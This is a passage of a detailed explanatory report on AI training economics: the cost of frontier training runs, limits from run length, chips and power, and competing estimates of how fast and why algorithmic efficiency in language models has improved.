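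The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compute figure covers the years since 2020, the price-performance figure begins in 2023, and the cost figure has no stated period. The implied growth in spending also ranges from 2.4 times a year, if compute growth is at the low end of its interval (four to six times a year) and price-performance growth is at the high end of its own, to 4.4 times a year, if the reverse is true.

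The balance can also shift from year to year. Epoch AI's sales data show that buyers spent 63% more on AI chips in 2025 than in 2024, while each dollar bought 91% more computing power. Better chips therefore contributed more than half of that year's growth in newly sold computing power. These figures cover all uses of AI chips, including running finished models for customers, so they do not show how the cost of training runs changed.

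### What one training run costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the computing costs of 41 models from late 2015 to 2023, all among the ten largest at release. A developer can use its chips again after a run, so the full purchase price would overstate the cost. Cottier and colleagues instead counted the value that the hardware lost during the run. They assumed that hardware loses 28% of its value each year as newer chips offer more for the same money:

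$$V = \frac{P}{10^{0.14a}} \qquad \text{cost} \approx 0.32 \times V \times N \times t$$

$P$ is the purchase price per chip, including its share of the server and network. $V$ is the chip's value when the run starts, $a$ years after the chip became available. $N$ is the number of chips, and $t$ is the length of the run in years. The factor 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss that corresponds to the 28%.

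Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 year-old chips that cost $30,000 each when new. Each chip is worth about $21,700 when training starts, and the run costs about $17 million plus electricity. Buying the chips would have cost $300 million. Cottier and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4 differ by a similar factor, with $40 million for the training run and $800 million for the hardware.

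By this method, the cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. A simpler method based on chip rental prices gave a factor of 2.5, but its cost estimates were about twice as high, presumably because large developers own their chips or negotiate lower rates. Estimates of growth are therefore more reliable than estimates of any single model's cost.

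On average, 44% of the cost of a training run went to the AI chips, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network that connects them, and 9% to energy. This breakdown excludes staff costs because they are hard to assign to a single run. For four models (GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development, including experiments and failed attempts. Research staff made up 29% to 49%, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff share is a rough guess because it relies on assumptions about how much time each listed contributor spent on the model. It hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, since the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 while hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million.

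The gap between 2.4 and 3.5 times a year has several likely causes. Cottier and colleagues included image and game systems and began in 2016, while Epoch AI's dashboard focuses on language models, whose compute has grown faster. Google also did not sell its chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost, partly from manufacturing costs. Without the models trained on these chips, costs grew about three times a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7, which includes 3.5. A rate of about three also fits the rest of the data better. If compute grew about fourfold a year, as in the three-way split, and costs grew 2.4-fold, price-performance and utilization together must have improved by 70% to 75% a year. If costs grew threefold, the required improvement is about 40%.

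Since GPT-4, the cost of the most expensive training runs has fallen behind even the slower trend. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's cost estimates shows that the record cost had risen roughly tenfold by July 2026, or about twofold a year. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, took 45 times as much compute as GPT-4. If price-performance rose 49% a year between the two, Astra cost about 11 times as much to train as GPT-4, or $450 million. Cottier and colleagues had expected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027, which now looks too early.

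### Which limit comes first

Run length is the only factor for which there is a dated estimate of when growth will end. A developer who starts a run later can use better chips and methods but has less time before a planned release. If the developer cannot change either during the run, the effective compute of a run of $T$ years is proportional to

$$T\,e^{-gT}$$

where $g$ is the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms. The best length is $1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 = 1.40$ and the best length is 8.6 months. Since 2020, the runs of the largest language models have become 1.4 times longer every year. At that pace they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

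This limit is soft, because by the same formula a year-long run gives only 6% less effective compute than one of 8.6 months. The best length also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain. It is about a year if they improve twofold annually and less than six months if they improve sixfold. Developers who can improve their methods during a run have less reason to stop early. Still, run length cannot keep growing 40% a year for long. If it stops growing, and the other factors keep growing at the same rate, compute growth for the largest language models will fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year.

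Chip production would matter more once training runs stopped getting longer. Training compute could then grow faster than the world's stock of Nvidia chips only if single runs used a larger share of that stock. The computing power of the hardware behind frontier training runs has grown about 2.4 times a year, and the stock of Nvidia chips has grown 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

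The supply of new chips is also growing more slowly than it did. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 sold in large numbers after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they could increase their share three- to fivefold at most, even if every other user gave up its chips.

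Power is a less immediate limit for single runs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated in 2025 that the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year, about half as fast as compute was growing. More efficient chips, lower precision and longer runs made up the difference, so power needs would grow faster if runs stopped getting longer. A data center that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so companies must commit to the power supply long before they train a model. So far they have built fast enough. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, faster than the hardware used for the largest runs.

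The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. A nine-month run there at 35% utilization would use 13 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's and cost roughly $6 billion at Astra's cost per operation. The immediate constraint is therefore whether a company would pay that much and reserve the whole site for nine months.

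## How fast have algorithms improved?

Every year, developers need several times less training compute to reach the same performance. Central estimates range from a 1.7-fold reduction a year, for image recognition in the 2010s, to a 60-fold reduction a year, for recent language models. The best-supported figure for language models up to 2023 is a threefold reduction a year. The rate has probably been higher since then, but most of the higher estimates are based on a few models. They also measure how fast developers catch up with an existing result, which is easier than setting a new record.

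### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

In the simpler of two methods for measuring algorithmic progress, researchers choose a performance level, such as AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They list the models that reached it and keep only those that took less training compute than every earlier one. They then plot these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their dates and draw a straight line through the points. The slope gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that level.

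Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used this method in 2020. They trained open-source versions of well-known image recognizers and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet. After seven years, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut costs 11-fold over the same period. Hernandez and Brown allowed no training data other than ImageNet, so better data cannot explain the gain.

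Progress looked faster on three other tasks, for which OpenAI compared only two systems each:

- A transformer translated from English to French better than an older network with 61 times less compute, three years later. That is 3.9-fold a year.
- DeepMind's AlphaZero reached the level of AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute, one year later.
- OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 and surpassed the original with a fifth of the compute, three months later. At that pace, the requirement would fall 625-fold in a year.

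The last rate is unlikely to continue for a year, because a team that repeats its own project already knows what worked and can make that saving only once.

The method also misses the progress that first made a result possible. Hernandez and Brown note that a breakthrough may reduce the compute needed for a new ability from an impossible amount to a large but feasible one, and the measurement starts only after that. The method counts only the final training run, so if a developer finds an efficient network by training many candidates, the total excludes the compute used to train those candidates.

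### A scaling law that improves every year

The second method uses all the models with suitable data instead of only the most efficient ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, and let both count for more each year:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(N\,e^{g_N t}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D\,e^{g_D t}\right)^{\beta}}$$

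As before, $L$ is the loss, $E$ its irreducible part, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The variable $t$ is the number of years between a reference date and a model's publication. The two exponentials describe algorithmic progress, which makes the same number of parameters and the same amount of data more effective over time, at the yearly rates $g_N$ and $g_D$.

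One year of progress has the same effect as multiplying $N$ by $e^{g_N}$. If $g_N$ were 0.5, this factor would be 1.65, so a model published a year later would perform like one with 65% more parameters. Progress has the same kind of effect on the amount of data, $D$. Since training compute is about $6ND$, the two yearly factors multiply. If a year of progress multiplies effective parameters by 1.41 and effective data by 2, it multiplies effective compute by 2.8, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months.

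Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, most with $E$ set to zero because they could not estimate it well from the data. They compared the versions by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

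The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 has a similar central estimate of eight months but a much wider 90% interval, from 2 to 22 months. This means the requirement falls about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. From 2014 to 2023, the slow end amounts to a 30-fold saving and the fast end to a roughly (2 × 10<sup>16</sup>)-fold saving.

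The 2024 preprint estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by about 22,000-fold over those nine years, though no comparison in its data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the algorithmic gain by the growth in physical compute gives the growth in effective compute, the amount a developer using the old methods would have needed. On a logarithmic scale, more physical compute accounts for almost 60% of that growth and better algorithms for the rest. The exact split is uncertain because developers usually adopted new methods and larger models at the same time.

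Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had developed this approach in 2022 for ImageNet and found a halving time of nine months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their 95% interval as 4 to 25 months, which includes OpenAI's estimate of 16 months. Thompson and colleagues found that three years of better methods on ImageNet were equivalent to ten times the compute. That is a 2.2-fold improvement a year, or a halving time of about 11 months, which falls between the other two estimates. The two methods therefore agree fairly well for image recognition.

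### Selection bias

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on which laboratories train on the most data.

Suppose that one laboratory has better methods than its rivals and also trains on more data. Both advantages lower its loss, but the formula includes only the amount of data, so the fitted $\beta$ is too high. The yearly gain $g_D$ measures how much extra data would lower the loss as much as a year of better methods does. If data seems more powerful than it is, less extra data appears necessary, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If the laboratory with the best methods instead saves money by training on less data, because it can lead the field anyway,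 data seems to help less than it does, $\beta$ is too low, and the estimate of progress is too high.

Whitfill simulated the effect with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The fitted formula gave 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

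Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate is too high. In experiments that change the amount of data and keep the algorithms fixed, $\beta$ is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means they overstated the rate ninefold. If the same error applied to compute as a whole, the compute required would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, has called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

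A ninefold error is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons such as the 61-fold saving in translation, even though the transformer was an unusually large advance. Whitfill also calls the calculation a first pass, because the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to a gap in scale between the models in their data and those in the experiments. The criticism is a good reason to distrust the precision of the eight-month figure, but it is weaker evidence that progress was slow. It also applies to almost every estimate that uses published models, because developers choose how much compute to use knowing how good their methods are.

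### Estimates from recent language models

Data on newer models point to faster progress. In their 2025 study of the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues related a model's ability to its training compute $C$:

$$\text{ability} = k \ln C + b$$

The slope $k$ is the gain from more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. $k$ was estimated by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, so that algorithmic progress would not affect the result. Only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data, and their average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six.

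Because $k$ is in the exponent, small differences in it change the estimate a lot. The slope from Llama 2 alone ($k$ = 0.20) gives a fourfold reduction a year, while the slope from Llama 3.1 alone ($k$ = 0.12) gives a 20-fold reduction. The sixfold figure depends on twelve models, four from each family. Ho and colleagues suspected that the Llama 3.1 slope was wrong but had no strong reason to exclude it.

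The simpler method, applied to ten overlapping ranges of ability, gave yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. One range gave 300-fold, and the next, which started and ended only a tenth of a unit higher, gave 10-fold. A tenth of a unit is about two months of progress at the usual pace, so the two ranges should have given similar results.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, uses the same method. MIRI researcher Aaron Scher measured the ability of models from 2023 to 2025 with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The median reduction across ability levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, was about 60-fold. The median is the better summary because one ability level had a rate of 30,000-fold a year,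 which affects an average far more.

Such extreme rates arise when a line runs through very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that is a 5<sup>12</sup>-fold reduction, or about 244 million-fold. The gap exists because xAI used a lot of compute for the performance it got. The method also tends to overstate progress, because it keeps the models with the lowest compute, and some of those qualify only because someone underestimated their compute. As more models come out, large underestimates become more likely, and the line gets steeper.

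### Evidence from prices

Prices provide a check on algorithmic progress without estimating training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price per token. It focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these, the cost of achieving a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12-fold a year on a mock mathematics competition.

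Part of the fall came from shrinking profit margins and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so competition keeps margins low. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Adjusting for a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs reduced these rates to 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9.

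The result applies only to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted cost on the science questions did not fall, although the interval includes a 1.7-fold yearly reduction. The study also measures the compute for running a model, which can fall while training compute rises, for instance when a developer trains a small model on much more data than usual. The figure of about threefold therefore only indirectly supports the similar estimate from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study.

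### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b compared

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b illustrate these rates. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in August 2025. Training it took about as much compute as training GPT-3 had in 2020, roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but it scores much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Since the two models used about the same compute, the difference must come from better methods and data.

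Turning the difference into a rate requires an estimate of how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the newer score. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho estimated this from the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier, non-reasoning models. The result is a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

The two releases were 5.2 years apart, so the total gain is between 2<sup>5.2</sup> and 5<sup>5.2</sup>, or about 40-fold to 4,000-fold. With the older methods, a developer would have needed between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to match gpt-oss-20b. The lower figure is about half of GPT-4's training compute, and the upper figure is slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's.

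The comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI's methods were already improving between its earlier models, so their scores rose faster with compute than they would have with fixed methods. This makes the older methods look better than they were and understates the yearly gain. The comparison also counts only training compute, which overstates the gain because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and uses far more compute than GPT-3 to answer a question.

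### What training compute leaves out

Some models also owe their efficiency to a larger model whose training compute is usually not counted. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. By the usual count, that is a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but including BERT's own training brings the total to 103% of the original compute, which leaves no gain.

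Ho and colleagues' 2025 study excluded models known to be distilled. Including them lowered the central estimate only from sixfold to fivefold a year, which suggests that distillation does not explain the high rates. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some of the remaining models may have been distilled.

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pre-training, so it misses the roughly tenfold saving from the post-training methods behind reasoning models. Later studies include some of these gains but have little data on how much compute went into post-training. A study that counts the higher scores but not the extra compute overstates progress. Reasoning models also shift costs from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any given score became cheaper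 to reach.

Developers also increasingly train their models for the tasks that appear in benchmarks, so a new model can match an old one's score with less compute yet be less useful for other tasks. Ho and colleagues tested this by estimating each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks on which major developers publish results and once from benchmarks they ignore. Estimated ability was higher on the first set by about two to three months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, which is mildly reassuring. However, the test used only 19 benchmarks, and training on mathematics or programming in general could raise scores on both sets.

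### How the estimates compare

The table converts all the estimates to a yearly reduction in compute.

| Source | What it measures | Reduction per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Training to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Training for ImageNet | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
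| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Running open-weight models (science questions) | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a given ability | 6× | 1–50× (range across model families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with an earlier model | 16× to 60× | 2–200× (80%, around a best guess of 20×) |

Other publications use different figures within this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reduction of two- to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the sixfold estimate for modern models. In the same newsletter article, Anson Ho gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Ho described the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and said the guess might change from day to day.

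In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli estimated a much lower figure of 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 7.5. This is a weighted average of four estimates. Half of the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' result for science questions, and the rest is split equally among Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, and a very low estimate of the gains that do not depend on the scale of training.

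The estimates of 2.5 and 10 differ partly because they serve different purposes. Tadepalli asks whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own development without more computing power, which depends on how efficiently they run. Ho's guess is about training, gives more weight to recent models, and includes post-training, for which there is hardly any public data. The case for a rate well above threefold is reasonable, since reasoning methods alone brought a large gain within about a year, but no study has measured a tenfold rate with much precision.

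### Why catching up is faster than moving ahead

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because people use "algorithmic progress" to mean two things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a result that an earlier model achieved. Frontier progress is how much better algorithms improve the best models when training compute is held constant. Scher's 16- to 60-fold range is explicitly an estimate of catch-up progress.

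Developers who are catching up have several advantages. They know the goal is achievable, and they may know roughly how the first team reached it. They can train on the first model's outputs, which often takes far less compute than learning the same abilities from ordinary text. They also benefit if the first team was wasteful, as xAI apparently was with Grok 4. Hernandez and Brown described a similar pattern in 2020, in which a new ability first takes a great deal of compute and later versions become much more efficient.

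Most of these advantages disappear at the frontier. Distillation can give a small model most of a large model's abilities, but it is not a way to build a better large model with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues' price data fit this account. The cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Models had reached the high scores most recently, so cheap imitations were still appearing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation and designs that use only part of the network for each token as possible causes.

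Frontier progress is harder to measure, because it requires knowing how well a much larger model would have performed with older methods, and companies rarely spend millions of dollars to find out. The best available estimate comes from the formula in Ho and colleagues' 2025 study. Without any growth in training compute, the best models would still have improved at a little over half the actual pace, by about 0.3 units a year instead of 0.55 (roughly 7 points on the ECI's scale instead of 12 or 13). This estimate assumes that the new methods work as well in small training runs as in large ones.

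## Where did the algorithmic gains come from?

Most of the measured gains in language-model training up to 2023 probably came from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute the larger the model is. This estimate is based on very small experiments, so their exact share is uncertain. Better training data has also raised benchmark scores, especially in recent years. If a method's benefit depends on the developer's compute, nobody can divide progress cleanly between compute and algorithms.

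### Dividing the credit

In 2024, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide credit for the fall in perplexity among the factors that contributed to it. The method introduces the factors one at a time in every possible order, then averages the change each one makes across all the orders. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next word. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 50 equally likely words.

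Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More scale alone would lower it to 50, better algorithms alone to 80, and both together to 40.

| Order | Fall due to scale | Fall due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Scale first | 50 | 10 |
| Algorithms first | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 15 |

Scale therefore gets 75% of the credit. Ho and colleagues' calculation had four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and how efficiently the algorithms used each of them. Adding them up in pairs gives these shares:

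| Comparison | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 59% | 41% |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| 2016 LSTM to 2018 transformer | 79% | 21% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all the pairs Ho and colleagues compared, scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. The share due to algorithms shrank over time. They think this is mainly because spending on compute accelerated, since they found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress.

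A newer analysis of benchmark scores supports this for the largest models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the rise in scores from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 among scale, shared algorithmic progress, company-specific methods, and traits of individual models. Scale accounts for more than the whole rise. This is possible because the contribution from individual models' traits was negative. It was about half as large as the total rise, which suggests that the split is rough.

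By convention, Shapley values split any overlap between the effects of two factors equally. In the example, the overlap is 10 points, so each factor loses five. Ho and colleagues' formula also assumes that a year of progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models. They tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well, so published results could not settle whether the savings depend on model size.

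### Testing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the estimated 22,000-fold gain from individual inventions. They started with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory of what it has read. A transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available and calculates how relevant each one is to the next prediction. In training, it can process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits GPUs.

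In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one part of a modern design with an older version and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, and found these savings:

- Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it: 1.87-fold.
- AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights: 1.67-fold.
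- Rotary encoding, a way of telling the model the order of the tokens: 1.44-fold.
- SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer: 1.17-fold.
- Different schedules for how fast the model learns during training: less than 5%.

The changes saved less compute together than their separate gains imply. Multiplying those gains gives a 21.7-fold reduction in compute from an LSTM to a modern transformer, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four parts of the transformer at once, they expected a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency but found a 1.33-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because the parts do not match. Replacing a single part therefore exaggerates its contribution.

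Other studies estimate the gains from improvements that are hard to test in a small model. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, improve efficiency about twofold. Better datasets improve it up to threefold, and better ways of dividing text into tokens about 1.6-fold. Including these, the total is still only about 76-fold, or about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain.

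### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. For each design, they fitted the best loss at each amount of compute with the formula

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. To get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much.

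Setting the two losses equal shows how the gap grows. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is proportional to

$$C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

where $C$ is the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the gap about 2.4 times larger. At the compute typical of 2017, it comes to about 77-fold, not far from the 61-fold saving that OpenAI found in translation. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, though their interval reached 46-fold.

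The smaller improvements showed no such growth. A transformer with the four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one.

The other change that mattered more at scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following their rule would use about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. In 2022, DeepMind's study of a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow about equally, or about tenfold each in this example. Kaplan and colleagues erred partly because their models were small. The two rules perform about equally well at the scale of those models, but the older rule wastes more and more compute as scale increases.

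Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023, the gains since the LSTM are as follows:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 5.86 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7× | 1.31 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6× | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 8.12 | |

The transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88% of the gain, measured on a log scale. Most of the remaining 12% is the twofold saving assumed for mixture-of-experts designs.

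The rebalancing figure assumes that developers followed the older rule before 2022, which is unknown for many models. The total is within a factor of 6.5 of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate, but this is only weak confirmation because Whitfill's criticism of that estimate suggests it could be much too high.

### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

If these results hold, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new algorithms came from the growing benefit of a few old ones. A developer who switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2017 and invented nothing afterwards would still have seen the advantage over LSTMs grow each year, as long as the training runs got larger. For a training run of only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the improvements up to 2023 might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 20, which is less than the 32-fold gain from ten years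 of Moore's law.

The measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm researchers use as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Both rates are correct, and a high rate relative to an old baseline does not imply any progress relative to current models.

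*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows the problem with a simple formula. Forecasters often assume that capability equals $A \cdot T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. They then estimate $A$ by dividing capability by compute. The paper's extreme alternative is

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Let $A$ be 100 and $T$ be 10, so capability is 100. If compute doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. A forecaster who uses the common formula would calculate that algorithms had become twice as good (400/20 instead of 100/10), although nobody had changed them. If compute instead stayed at 10, even a tenfold improvement in algorithms would achieve nothing.

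A reader's comment on Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, raises a good objection. Ho and colleagues' 2024 data include models of many sizes from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the formula should show no progress. In practice, newer models were usually larger, which makes algorithmic progress hard to separate from the effect of size. Ho and colleagues could not test the question in their 2025 study either, because they had too few models at widely different amounts of compute.

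### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho finds the argument for scale-dependent gains plausible but objects to extrapolating it over about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and nobody knows whether the two curves stay straight up to 10<sup>22</sup>.

The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP held fixed, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper, which Gundlach and colleagues submitted to ICML 2026, had a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. The share from scale-dependent changes was close to 90% in both versions, so it is more reliable than the total.

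The comparison may be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years looking for the best settings for transformers and have put much less effort into large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted the learning rate separately for each design. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs. But they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

Scale could also matter more than the paper estimates. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grew with compute. One estimated a sevenfold saving at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above the constant twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

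Anson Ho also objects that the experiments leave out better data and post-training. The paper covers only pre-training up to 2023, before the first reasoning models. It mentions a threefold saving from data but does not include it in the 3,360 figure.

### The case for better data

Anson Ho doubts that new designs alone can explain progress as fast as the highest estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the gain, and considers Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) the best case for this view.

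Millidge's evidence, as Ho reports it, covers how developers prepare training data and how much they spend on it. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter and rewrite the text, and often have other models generate more of it for the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This evidence shows that developers value better data, but it doesn't measure how much compute better data saves.

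Millidge also compares two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their designs are almost identical, but Qwen3 is far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. Some of that advantage comes from the larger size of Qwen3's dataset. Millidge admits that the case rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

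Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with every combination. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests.

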